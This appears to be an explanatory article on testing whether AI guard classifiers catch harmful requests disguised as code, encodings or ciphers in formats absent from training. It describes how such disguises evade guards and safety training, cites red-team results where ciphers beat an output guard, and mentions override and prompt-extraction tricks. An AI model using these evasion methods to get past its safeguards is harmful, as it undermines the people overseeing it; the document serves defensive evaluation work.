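# Do guard classifiers trained on disguised requests catch unseen programming languages and encodings?

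## Guard classifiers, disguised requests and the question of transfer

A guard classifier, or guard, is a model that labels the text going into or coming out of a language model as harmful or harmless. It is separate from the model it protects (the guarded model), so a developer can retrain it without changing that model. Most current guards are small language models fine-tuned on labelled examples, mostly in plain language. Users can also write a harmful request as a Python function, a database query, a string of Base64 or a cipher, and guards miss many of these disguised requests. Some developers have responded by adding disguised requests to the training data. The question of transfer is whether a guard trained on them also catches requests in notations absent from that data.

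### Where a guard sits

An input guard reads the prompt before the guarded model does. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on two open guards from Astroware AI, describes the usual arrangement, in which the guard returns a safety label and the application then passes the prompt on, blocks it, logs it or sends it to a human reviewer. An output guard reads the reply instead. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put both kinds of guard on Anthropic's Claude models. Their output guard rescores the reply at every token (the word fragments a language model writes in), so the system can stop a reply partway.

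Some replies make sense only next to the prompt they answer, so an output guard that sees the reply alone will miss them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the input guard with one that also reads the reply together with its prompt. Human testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of guards and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but two vulnerabilities are too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

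When requests are disguised, a guard's position can matter more than its quality. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked GPT-4o to decrypt short texts and placed Llama Guard, a widely used open guard from Meta, either before or after it. Without a guard, GPT-4o exactly recovered 76% of the harmful instructions written in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. Llama Guard caught almost nothing when it checked the input, and the rate fell only to 73%. When it checked the output, the rate fell to 7%, because the decrypted text was in plain English. Maskey and colleagues count much of that drop as over-refusal, since decoding a harmful sentence is not the same as helping with it. Checking the output also has this advantage only when the reply is in a notation the guard can read.

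### From score to verdict

A guard bases its label for each text *x* on a score, *s*(*x*). The operator picks a threshold *t*, and the system flags *x* when *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*. Guards that answer with a word also have a score. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, obtained it for two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, by comparing the model's scores for "safe" and "unsafe" at the position where the verdict appears. The guard blocks the text when "unsafe" scores higher.

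Two rates describe how well this works:

- recall = harmful inputs flagged ÷ all harmful inputs
- false-positive rate = harmless inputs flagged ÷ all harmless inputs

Suppose a hypothetical test set holds 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags 180 of the harmful requests and 30 of the harmless ones, for a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%. At a threshold of 0.8, it flags 150 harmful and 5 harmless requests, so recall falls to 75% and the false-positive rate to 0.5%. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, the higher threshold would wrongly flag 25,000 fewer of them each day.

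Since nearly all real traffic is harmless, operators tend to fix the false-positive rate first and accept whatever recall results. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the guard would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. But a false-positive rate measured on everyday chat is a poor guide to how often a guard will block harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave WildGuard 100 harmless plain-language prompts on the same topics as a set of harmful ones, it blocked 45 of them.

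### Formats, sorted by what it takes to read them

The format of a request is the notation it is written in, which can be plain language, a programming language, markup, a text encoding or a cipher. Formats differ in what a reader needs to recover the content.

A request written as Python, SQL, Rust, JSON or LaTeX needs the least decoding, because most of its ordinary words usually stay readable in strings, comments, variable names or field labels. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) also points to keywords such as "if", "for", "while" and "return", which newer programming languages took from older ones. Still, shared words do not guarantee that a model treats two formats alike. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measured how close eleven programming languages are to English descriptions inside three code models.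 Python and Ruby were close, and systems languages were farthest away. Java ranked at the bottom even though it shares the most tokens with English. The study tested code models, not guards, but its results are a reason not to assume that a guard that succeeds on Python will also succeed on a systems language like Rust.

Standard encodings such as Base64, hexadecimal and Morse code disguise text with a fixed public rule that a short program can reverse. A language model must have learned the rule in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents, and that depends on how often the rule appeared there. On a scale from 0 to 1, Maskey and colleagues scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.98 for restoring Morse code but 0.07 for Bacon's cipher, which also replaces each letter with a short run of symbols and is hardly more difficult for a person with a table. Bacon's cipher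 may score lower because it is rarer in pretraining data or because it makes the text longer. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that it stretches a text to 7.93 times its original number of tokens, compared with 2.48 times for a Caesar cipher.

Reading a keyed cipher requires both the method and the key, which is the size of the shift in a Caesar cipher and a keyword in a Vigenère cipher. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-4 on all 25 shifts of the alphabet. GPT-4 scored 0.50 or more on the three shifts most common in web text and below 0.03 on every other, though the procedure is identical. For a language model, a cipher with a popular key can therefore be close to a standard encoding. Later models do better on some of these ciphers (the 2025 benchmark found OpenAI's o4-mini well ahead of GPT-4o on Atbash, which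 reverses the alphabet), so the GPT-4 scores are a better guide to the pattern than to present ability.

Invented notations do not appear on the web, so the reader has to learn their rules from the prompt. *Rashid* (2026) used keyed letter substitution to make real languages unfamiliar, then gave a model examples and word meanings to work from. When told to undo the cipher before translating, the model averaged 36 on chrF, a translation score based on overlapping characters. A model that had actually undone the cipher should have scored close to 61. This one relied on the word list and examples instead. Invented notations give a guard less prior knowledge to use than any other format, because its training cannot have included the particular code.

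### Why a guard misses what the guarded model understands

The standard explanation for why disguised requests get past safety training is mismatched generalization, a term from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that safety training never touches, such as following instructions in Base64, and uses them without its usual caution. This account concerned a model's own refusals. In a Base64 test of 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 complied with 34%. The older, weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, and 91% of its answers were unclear, mostly because it could not understand the request. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the mismatched generalization account and adds that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns in its limited data.

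A guard faces the same mismatch and usually a second one, because the model it protects may be able to read formats that the guard cannot. Guards have to run on every request, so developers keep them small. The HaloGuard models have 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. Sharma and colleagues also tried to limit the overhead, but reported that their guards still added 23.7% to the cost of running the system. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag what is written in it, and that safety mechanisms need to be about as capable as the model they protect. A guard can also recover the content and still answer "safe", and it takes a separate investigation to tell this failure from an inability to decode. Whatever the mix of these failures, neither Llama Guard 3 nor WildGuard blocked more than 2% of harmful prompts in any genuine cipher that Zhang and colleagues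 tried.

When a guard misses harmful requests in some format, little harm results as long as the guarded model cannot read that format either. Wei and colleagues noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13, but that a successor might. An operator who upgrades the guarded model and keeps the old guard may therefore open a gap that earlier tests could not have found.

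### Format augmentation, and what a guard may learn from it

Format augmentation is the obvious countermeasure. The developer rewrites copies of labelled training examples in other formats, such as hexadecimal, and keeps each example's "harmful" or "harmless" label. Sharma and colleagues describe a broad version, in which the meaning-preserving "transformations" of their synthetic data include translation, paraphrase and known evasion techniques. The training set behind *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a compact guard for Russian and English, includes 38,729 harmful and harmless rows that each carry one of eight obfuscations. Its developers also tested three changes that they had left out of training, but these were lower case, upper case and informal rewording, which alter the text far less than an unseen cipher would. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports 210,396 source records with a mechanical transformation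 such as an encoding, a markup wrapper or altered spacing. Its developers apply the same wrappers to a harmful request and to its benign twin, a harmless request on the same topic, so that the wrapper does not indicate the label. They aim to keep common obfuscations inside the training distribution, not "to teach arbitrary decoding".

That modesty is sensible because a guard can fit augmented data in several ways, which lead to very different results on a held-out format (one the developer excludes from training and uses only for testing).

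Training on disguised requests may teach the guard to judge content whatever the format. Research on language models gives this some support. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) found that models place inputs with the same meaning near one another in their middle layers, across human languages and also for arithmetic and code. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that two code models, DeepSeek and Qwen, each use some of the same neurons for equivalent constructs in Python and Rust, although DeepSeek shared 1.94 times as much as Qwen. If training ties the guard's verdict to such shared representations, detection should improve on new formats that its underlying model can read, but not on those it can't. Recall on the held-out format would then rise while the false-positive rate on benign twins stayed low. Neither study looked at guards, and both leave open whether fine-tuning for a safety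 verdict uses the shared representations.

A guard might just as well learn to recognise only the training formats. It would handle Base64 because it had seen thousands of Base64 examples, much as GPT-4 handled the popular shifts but not neighbouring ones. Recall would then rise sharply on the training formats and stay about the same on others, perhaps with a small gain on closely related ones. The false-positive rate on a held-out format would also stay low, because the guard would let nearly everything through.

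The remaining possibility is that the guard learns to treat odd-looking text as harmful. An early version of HaloGuard did this with languages. Its developers had translated only the harmful examples, and the guard then flagged harmless sentences in non-Latin scripts, including a Chinese remark about nice weather, with near-total confidence. A perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, is cruder but behaves the same way. When Maskey and colleagues tried one, GPT-4o's rate of exact decryption on *harmless* Caesar texts fell from 90% to 10%. Morse passed through the filter untouched, so what counts as odd-looking depends on the measure. Such a guard, a format detector, has high recall on a held-out format but flags the benign twins almost as often.

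The table gives invented counts for a guard before augmentation and for the same guard under each hypothesis. Each cell shows how many of 100 harmful requests the guard flags, then how many of 100 benign twins it flags.

| Guard | Training formats | Held-out format its underlying model can read | Held-out format it cannot read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before augmentation | 20 / 3 | 20 / 3 | 2 / 2 |
| Judges content in any format | 90 / 4 | 84 / 5 | 3 / 2 |
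| Recognises training formats only | 90 / 4 | 23 / 3 | 2 / 2 |
| Treats odd-looking text as harmful | 95 / 80 | 92 / 78 | 90 / 85 |

The format detector would look like the best of the four guards to anyone who considered only recall. Zhang and colleagues point out that a guard that flags every unusual format has a perfect block rate, which is meaningless until someone also tests the guard on harmless text in the same encoding. The last column helps identify what triggers a guard. If the underlying model cannot decode a format, high recall on that format cannot come from the content, and the tester should suspect that the guard is responding to either the look of the text or the wrapper, the words around the encoded request that announce it.

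Real guards may not fit into just one row. Zhang and colleagues found little sign that Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard is a pure format detector, and the near-zero block rates on ciphers are consistent with that, but heavy augmentation could make another guard behave more like one. A single guard might also classify by content across programming languages, where the words are visible and the underlying model was trained on millions of files, but only memorise the ciphers it was shown. A good score on a held-out format therefore depends heavily on how different that format is from the ones in training, so choosing what to hold out is the first important decision in the test.

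## Choosing which formats to keep out of training

An "unseen format" can range from a different cipher key to a notation that did not exist when the developer trained the guard. A score on unseen formats means little unless the tester states how much they differ from the formats used in training.

### Levels of novelty

The test that differs least from training uses new requests in a known format. For example, the developer trains the guard on Base64, and the tester gives it Base64 requests that are not in the training data. A pass shows that the guard has not simply memorised examples. It does not show transfer to other formats, but the tester needs the score as a baseline for every held-out format.

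A new key for a known cipher is a slightly harder test. The training data might contain Caesar shifts of 3 and 7, and the test a shift of 11. A guard that passes is not tied to particular scrambled alphabets, but it may still fail on a different cipher. It may not even have decoded the text, since it could rely on word lengths and doubled letters, which a simple letter substitution preserves under any key. Having few possible keys also limits the test. A developer who trains on 20 of the 25 Caesar shifts has only five left for testing.

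A new member of a known family might be Rust when the training data included C, or hexadecimal when it included Base64. Testing on such a format is useful in practice, because a user who finds one format blocked can easily try a similar one. But a pass does not show that the guard would have caught requests in the new format without a related one in training. The tester also has to judge what counts as a family, and the earlier results for Java suggest that families based on surface features may not match how a model represents the formats.

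To test a guard on a whole new family of formats, the developer keeps every format built on the same principle, such as all ciphers, out of training. If the guard then flags harmful ciphertext and passes harmless ciphertext, its decisions probably depend on the content. But the underlying model may have learned those ciphers in pretraining, so the result does not show that the guard could handle an unpublished code.

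A guard cannot have seen in training a notation that was invented afterward. However, the prompt must then explain the notation, and the guard may react to the explanation instead of the request. Blocking a harmful request therefore shows that the guard can read the notation only if it also lets through harmless requests that come with the same explanation.

These levels do not rank formats by difficulty. A guard trained only on ciphers would probably do better on LaTeX, which is a new family but leaves its words visible, than on a training cipher with a new keyword. The tester should therefore report both how far a format is from the training data and how much decoding it takes.

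### Formats the guarded model can read

Missing a request written in a cipher does no harm if the guarded model cannot read that cipher, so a test full of such ciphers would not measure a real risk. The tester should therefore check that the guarded model can read each candidate format before holding it out.

Sharma and colleagues did this prompt by prompt for *Constitutional Classifiers*. They ran their disguised requests on a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to help users but not to avoid harm, and dropped every prompt that didn't produce a harmful answer. They also compared each answer with the model's answer to the plain version of the request. If the two overlapped too little, they took this to mean that the disguise had changed the question, and removed the prompt.

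This check uses a helpful-only model, one that does not refuse requests. With an ordinary model, the tester could mistake a refusal for an inability to read the format and discard prompts that a less cautious model would answer. Outside testers rarely have access to a helpful-only model, but they can send the guarded model harmless requests in the same format and see whether it answers them correctly.

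The check can change the result considerably. Suppose a test has 200 harmful requests in some cipher, and the guarded model can work out only 20 of them. If the guard flags 100 of the 200 but only 4 of those 20, its recall is 50% on the full set and 20% on the requests that could do damage. In other cases, recall can be higher on the requests that could do damage than on the full set. The tester has to repeat the check whenever the operator upgrades the guarded model.

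### Leaving out one format or its whole family

Suppose a developer has twelve readable formats in six families of two:

- scripting languages: Python and Ruby
- systems languages: C and Rust
- query languages: SQL and GraphQL
- markup: LaTeX and HTML
- text encodings: Base64 and hexadecimal
- letter-substitution ciphers: Caesar and Atbash

In a leave-one-family-out design, the developer trains a guard on ten formats, tests it on the two from the missing family, and repeats this for each family, which takes six training runs. In a leave-one-format-out design, the developer trains each guard on eleven formats and tests it on the twelfth, which takes twelve runs. Both designs test every format as an unseen format, but in the leave-one-format-out design the training data includes the other format from the same family.

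For any format *f*, the difference between the two scores shows how much the sibling helped:

sibling gain(*f*) = recall on *f* with only *f* left out − recall on *f* with its whole family left out

Both guards must train on the same requests and the same number of disguised examples, or the difference in their results will also include the effect of more data. With 11,000 disguised examples, that means 1,000 for each of eleven formats or 1,100 for each of ten. The developer should also train a guard with no disguised examples, because it may already catch harmful requests in some formats. The table gives invented results for three of the twelve formats, with 200 harmful requests in each.

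| Held-out format | No augmentation | Whole family left out | Only this format left out | Sibling gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 40% | 74% | 80% | 6 points |
| Hexadecimal | 10% | 14% | 52% | 38 points |
| Atbash | 2% | 3% | 5% | 2 points |

For Rust, 34 of the 40 points gained come from training on other families, so this guard has learned something that transfers across families. Nearly all of the improvement on hexadecimal comes from training on Base64. A developer who ran only the leave-one-format-out design would report 52% recall on an unseen encoding and miss that recall would be much lower for an encoding without a close relative in training. Augmentation barely helps with Atbash in either design.

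Small differences, such as the six points for Rust, could be chance, because with 200 requests per score the 95% margin on a difference of this kind is roughly eight points either way. Two training runs on identical data can also produce somewhat different guards, so it is worth repeating the runs that matter most.

A developer who can run only one design should usually leave out whole families, since that takes half as many runs and is the harder test. The developer should also keep each family's score separate, because an average can hide complete failures. A guard that catches 90% of disguised requests in four families and none in the other two averages 60%, the same as a guard that catches 60% in all six.

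### The held-out set in Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues report that their guarded system blocked 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, while Claude without the guards blocked 14%. How strongly this supports transfer to unseen formats depends on what was in the test and which part of the system did the blocking.

For this experiment, they trained an input guard and an output guard from Claude 3.5 Haiku to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. They chose ten target queries and disguised them by combining techniques from published jailbreaks, internal attacks on prototypes, and text transformations that included ciphers and translation. Some of these transformations also appeared in the guards' training data, so the team built a held-out subset of 5,681 attempts using techniques absent from the augmentation pipeline. This subset includes some new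 jailbreaks and others designed to get around guards. The team had already filtered out attempts that did not work on the helpful-only model.

The 95% may not describe this subset. Sharma and colleagues call the attempts behind the figure "held-out" but do not connect it to the 5,681. In its February 2025 post announcing the work, Anthropic gives the same result as a fall in the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, based on 10,000 synthetic prompts. An appendix to the paper also mentions 10,000 outputs, for which the system blocked 96.70% of the attacks. The headline figure therefore seems to cover a larger set, which may or may not include the held-out subset. If the larger set includes the whole subset, the system blocked at least about 92% of the 5,681, because a 4.4% success rate means 440 successful attempts, and at worst all of them were in the subset. If the two sets overlap only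 partly or not at all, the headline figure sets no useful limit.

The figure also measures the whole system. An attempt succeeded only if Claude's final answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in a helpful-only model's answer, including at least two harmful ones. Everything else counted as blocked, whether a guard intervened, Claude refused or the answer was useless. Claude alone let 86% of the attempts through, so the guards clearly did most of the blocking. But they worked as a pair, and the transformations were new only to the input guard. The output guard saw Claude's replies, which could be ordinary text even when the prompt was not. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that these replies were not explicitly outside its training distribution, and the output guard did better on the held-out attempts than on the others. They suggest that the new jailbreaks often made Claude's answers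 worse and so more suspicious. The output guard's high recall is useful to an operator, but it is little evidence of whether a guard can read an unseen format.

The input guard's instructions also make results on held-out ciphers harder to interpret. Under them, the guard must flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language "regardless of the actual content", and any dialogue so obscure that it is unintelligible. This policy is defensible for a system meant to keep people from making chemical weapons, but it means the guard can catch a held-out cipher without decoding it. The guard would then also block harmless messages in that cipher. The increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on real Claude traffic does not show how often this happens, because a random sample of 5,000 conversations is unlikely to contain many ciphers.

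Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for the two guards. Among the combinations that stayed within set limits on false positives, they kept the one with the highest recall on "our jailbreaking dataset". They measured false positives on WildChat and on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. If the jailbreaking dataset included the held-out attempts, the new techniques were used to set the guards' thresholds, even though they weren't used to train the weights.

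With a single guard, this would hardly matter, because lowering the threshold can only raise recall. The best choice is the lowest threshold that the false-positive limit allows, whatever attacks are in the dataset. With two guards, many combinations of thresholds meet the limits, some stricter on prompts and others on replies, and the one with the highest recall may depend on which unseen attacks are in the dataset. The reported recall is therefore likely to be somewhat too high, though adjusting two numbers under fixed limits cannot explain a rise from 14% to 95%. The result is still weaker evidence than a test with thresholds fixed beforehand. It would be cleaner to choose the thresholds using attacks in training formats and open the held-out set only afterwards. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, set every threshold on known attacks alone, though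 for a different kind of detector.

The figure's precision is also easy to overstate. The margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points if the 10,000 attempts are treated as independent, but they all disguise the same ten queries, so the test is much more informative about variety in disguise than variety in content. A fixed test set also cannot adapt to the guard, as attackers can. In the public demonstration that followed, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking a guarded version of Claude. Four got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Anthropic listed ciphers and encodings that evaded the output guard among the most successful strategies.

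### How held-out formats leak back into training

Leakage means that the training data contains information about the test that it should not. The most familiar form is having the same requests in both the training and test sets. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 requests in twelve formats each and randomly assigns 80% of the 12,000 versions to training. Practically every request in the test set will also appear in training in another format. Keeping one format out of training entirely does not solve this, because the guard may still have been trained on each request in the other eleven. If it recognises a product name or unusual phrase that survives in a string or comment, it can classify the request correctly without having learned anything general about the new format.

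A developer can avoid sharing requests between training and test data by dividing them before conversion and keeping paraphrases and benign twins on the same side of the split. To see how much sharing matters, the developer can test the held-out format once with requests from training and once with new ones. The score on new requests measures transfer, and the difference between the scores estimates how much familiar requests inflate the result, provided that the two groups are equally difficult. Sharma and colleagues define their held-out subset only by its techniques, so its requests may or may not be new.

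Pretraining is a less obvious source of exposure, because a developer can keep SQL out of the guard's training data but the underlying model has probably read a great deal of it. Whether this counts as a leak depends on what the score is used to claim. For an operator who wants to know if the guard will catch SQL, the model's prior knowledge is a legitimate part of the answer. That knowledge is a problem when someone uses the score to predict results on a notation the model has never seen. One way to check its effect is to compare a popular cipher key with a rare one, as in the GPT-4 test of alphabet shifts. Starting from an existing guard or a safety-trained chat model adds another uncertainty, because its earlier safety training may have included the "unseen" disguises. Sharma and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by starting from a version of Haiku with pretraining only, though they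 chose it because it performed best.

Combining formats can make a test look far more varied than it is. Twelve formats yield 132 ordered pairs, such as Base64 inside a JSON-like field or a cipher inside a Python string, and a developer could call every pair unseen even though the guard has trained on all twelve formats. Such a test is useful because people do combine disguises, but it measures whether the guard can handle familiar formats together. Sharma and colleagues trained and tested on combinations. Their description doesn't make clear whether every technique in a held-out attempt had to be new or only one. If only one had to be new, the guard could sometimes have caught the attempt by detecting a technique from its training.

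Even with a clean split, the held-out families may closely resemble the ones in training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions over many queries. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier one and passes groups of linked queries to a neural network, which receives the strength and arrangement of the links but not the words. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn and tested on about 2,000 groups each time. Mean recall on the unseen families was 99.98% (99.90% for one and 100% for the other three), with no false positives.

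The four attacks find their wording by paraphrase, optimisation, a trained agent and random mutation, but they all produce long runs of similar queries. The network detects that pattern, so the families hardly differed for its purposes. In the paper's main tests, where attack families were not held out, recall was between 91% and 100%. Those tests scored individual queries in mixed traffic, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a held-out test that is at least as easy as the ordinary one raises doubts about how new the held-out material was. All the prompts were in English, and Nayan and colleagues warn that highly obfuscated queries might reduce the detector's sensitivity. The result is good evidence about repeated extraction attempts, but it provides no evidence about ciphers or programming languages.

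Holding out datasets has a similar weakness, because datasets from different sources can contain the same tricks. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's jailbreak detector PromptGuard 2 on a private benchmark built from datasets they had not used in training. The larger version caught 97.5% of English attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. But the detector is designed to catch explicit, repetitive tricks, such as telling a model to ignore its instructions. Qian and colleagues ran PromptGuard 2 on streams that switched to an attack method unknown to their own monitor, and it blocked 30.4% of the attacks that had originally succeeded against Llama 2. They used different attacks and counted only successful ones, so the gap does not measure how much detection worsens on new methods, but it does show how little an operator can learn about new methods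 from a score on new datasets.

Qian and colleagues also offer a way to measure resemblance. They worked with eleven attack methods and left out one at a time, for 330 configurations across several models, datasets and random seeds. Their monitors check a stream of attacks and raise an alarm when no known method explains it, rather than judging whether a prompt is harmful. One monitor, which uses only recent prompts, detected 45.8% of the unseen methods' streams (95% interval 33.5% to 62.7%). Another, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected 64.8% (49.0% to 79.3%). The intervals are wide because they reflect variation among only eleven methods. A format test with six families has the same problem, and adding thousands of prompts to each family will not fix it.

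To see how unusual a prompt is for a known method *k*, the monitor takes the guarded model's internal representation of the prompt and measures its distance from that method's typical prompts. It then computes *p*ₖ, which is roughly the share of reference prompts from method *k* that lie at least as far out. A small *p*ₖ means a poor match. Averaged over the prompts of an unseen method, the distance from the nearest known method is

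separation = minimum over *k* of the average of −log *p*ₖ

Qian and colleagues subtract the alarm threshold from this number. Across the eleven methods, the difference correlated with the detection rate at *r* = 0.98. The minimum matters because an unseen method can be nearly identical to one known method even if it is far from the other ten.

A tester could calculate the same quantity for formats, using the guard's representations and treating each training format as a known source. Greater distance makes a new source easier to notice, but it would probably make harmful content in a new format harder for the guard to recognise. If recall stays high only on held-out formats that are close to a training format, the guard has learned to recognise harmful content only in formats similar to those it was trained on. High recall on distant formats would be much stronger evidence of transfer, provided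 the guard does not also flag harmless text in those formats.

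## Building the test set and scoring transfer

Once the developer has chosen which formats to hold out, the tester builds and runs the test in five steps:

1. Write harmful requests and a benign twin for each one.
2. Convert both into every format, including the training formats.
3. Check that the meaning survived the conversion.
4. Fix the threshold using training formats only.
5. Score each held-out format separately, for recall and for false positives.

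### Harmful requests and their benign twins

On a test set that contains only attacks, a guard that flags everything gets a perfect score. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* makes this point about its own final test, in which all 156 requests are attacks. The guard caught 142 of them, but without harmless requests nobody can tell how selective it was. The same test also included 71 harmless replies, and the guard flagged 40 of them.

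Adding harmless prompts does not solve the problem if the tester then merges everything into one score. A common choice is F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful). With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a guard that flags everything has an F1 of 67 out of 100. This also happens with real guards. The developers of HiveTraceGuard-Pro ran 35 guards on XSafety, a public benchmark, and four flagged at least 95% of the harmless prompts. Three of those four had F1 scores between 71.7 and 96.0, while the best of the other 31 guards reached only 67.5. It is safer to report recall and the false-positive rate side by side, along with the difference between them:

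harm gap = recall − false-positive rate

A guard that flags everything has a harm gap of zero, and so does one that flags nothing.

The harmless prompts should cover the same topics as the harmful ones, or a guard could score well by recognising only dangerous subjects. *HaloGuard 1.0* sets out a strict way to write a benign twin of a harmful request. The twin keeps the topic and as much of the risky vocabulary as possible, and changes only the purpose. For example, the twin of a request about committing arson might ask for help with a fire investigation report. Zhang and colleagues took their pairs from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart.

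WildGuard wrongly flagged 45 of the 100 plain twins, which shows that twins are unusually difficult for harmless prompts. The tester should therefore add some ordinary harmless text, such as recipes and homework questions, in every format. If a guard flags a recipe written in a cipher, it can't be because the topic is dangerous.

### Converting the prompts and checking their meaning

A program can convert a request into an encoding or cipher, then check the result by decoding it and comparing it with the original. Zhang and colleagues used 19 disguises, all exactly reversible, and their code checks that each one decodes to the original.

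A request rewritten as Rust or SQL can't be mechanically decoded to recover the original. Someone who has not seen the original should therefore read the converted version, write down what it asks for and judge whether it is harmful. The harmless twins need this check too. If the conversion drops the words that made a request part of a fire investigation, the result may no longer be harmless, and the guard would be right to flag it. When a request fails the check in one format, the tester should remove it and its twin from every format so that all formats are scored on the same requests.

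A language model can do some of this checking, but only in formats it can read. The automatic quality check in *HaloGuard 1.0* skips encoded records because its model cannot decode them. *HaloGuard 1.0* also used a model to check whether translated harmful requests had kept their intent. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including manual review, had found accurate. For encoded text, it is more reliable to check the label on the plain version and then encode that version with a program.

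Conversions that reword a request need the most attention. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 30.7% of harmful requests after its developers rewrote them informally, compared with 4.1% of the originals. The guard may be worse at informal language, but if the rewriting also softened some of the requests, part of the increase comes from prompts that should no longer be labeled harmful.

### Fixing the threshold and running the guard

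The tester chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 1%, and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of harmless prompts in the training formats exceed. These prompts should be separate from the ones used for the final scores. The threshold then stays the same for every held-out format. An operator cannot adjust it for a format that nobody has anticipated, so a tester who adjusts it for a held-out format will overestimate the guard's performance, sometimes noticeably. For HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the best single threshold for all its development data improved average F1 (on a 0 to 1 scale) by less than 0.001, but tuning the threshold on one set of replies improved F1 by 0.061.

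To compare a guard before and after format augmentation, the tester should set each version's threshold separately, using the same rule. Augmentation might raise all of a guard's scores. With a threshold of 0.5 for both versions, the augmented version could then flag more harmful prompts only because it flags more prompts overall.

Running the plain prompts first can reveal mistakes in the test software. Zhang and colleagues initially looked for one guard's verdict in the wrong position and got a block rate of zero, although that guard blocks nearly everything. Some guards also return no usable verdict on some inputs, which could happen more often with strange-looking text. In the comparison of 35 guards, one returned no usable verdict on 421 of 1,709 prompts, the most of any guard, and the published scores leave such prompts out. To learn how the deployed system would behave, a tester should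 count each of these prompts as blocked or passed, depending on what that system does when the guard fails.

### The wrapper control

A guard that flags an encoded prompt may be reacting only to the wrapper text that identifies the encoding. The wrapper control tests for this by putting plain text, both harmful and harmless, in the same wrapper.

Zhang and colleagues used a one-line wrapper that names the encoding but does not ask the model to decode anything. The table shows WildGuard's results on one of their disguises, combining marks, which are Unicode signs attached to letters. Some counts are calculated from differences reported in the study.

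| Version of the prompt | Harmful flagged (of 100) | Harmless flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, no wrapper | 99 | 45 |
| Plain, in the wrapper | 99 | 44 |
| Encoded, in the wrapper | 25 | 5 |

Zhang and colleagues had decided to set aside any format in which a guard flags no more encoded attacks than harmless plain prompts in the same wrapper. WildGuard flagged 25 harmful encoded prompts and 44 harmless plain ones in this format, so they excluded it from their main results.

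The wrapper did not make WildGuard flag more harmless prompts, since the guard flagged 45 of the same prompts without it. The high number reflects how readily WildGuard flags harmless questions on dangerous topics. Encoding reduced flagging of both kinds of prompt, and the guard still flagged more harmful prompts than harmless ones, 25 against 5. The exclusion rule is strict because it compares encoded text with plain text, so a guard can fail it by being oversensitive to plain text. Reporting all six numbers lets readers see this.

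The control can also reveal an effect that a simpler comparison would miss. When Zhang and colleagues replaced letters with look-alike characters, WildGuard's harm gap was 52 points, almost the same as the 54 points for plain prompts. But the gap was only 36 points for plain prompts in the wrapper. The wrapper apparently made the guard less able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the encoding somehow reversed most of that loss. The 95% interval for the wrapper's effect runs from 4 to 32 points, but it was the only one of ten such intervals to exclude zero, so the result could be due to chance.

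For programming languages, the wrapper might be a sentence introducing a piece of code, and the control would put the plain request after that sentence.

### How much length alone could explain

A guard could show a clear harm gap by responding to prompt length instead of harmful content. The harmful prompts in JailbreakBench average 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8. If you pick one of each at random, the harmful prompt is longer about 65% of the time. Encoding preserves this difference, so a guard that tended to flag longer strings would flag more harmful prompts than harmless ones.

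Zhang and colleagues calculated the largest harm gap that such a guard could achieve. They counted how many of the 200 prompts in a format the real guard had flagged, harmful and harmless together, and called this number *k*. They then imagined a rule that flags either the *k* longest or the *k* shortest prompts, whichever separates the two groups better:

length bound = share of harmful prompts among those *k* − share of harmless prompts among those *k*

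Here each share is a fraction of the 100 prompts of that kind, so the bound can be compared directly with the guard's harm gap.

For example, WildGuard flagged 73 harmful and 29 harmless prompts when the words were in reverse order, so *k* was 102 and the harm gap was 44 points. The best rule based on length in characters would flag 62 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, a gap of 22 points. Using length in the guard's own tokens, the best rule would flag 68 and 34, a gap of 34 points. Length in tokens could therefore account for up to 34 of WildGuard's 44 points, but a check in characters alone would have put the limit at 22. Zhang and colleagues kept six results, all of which exceeded the higher of the two bounds by 10 to 32 points.

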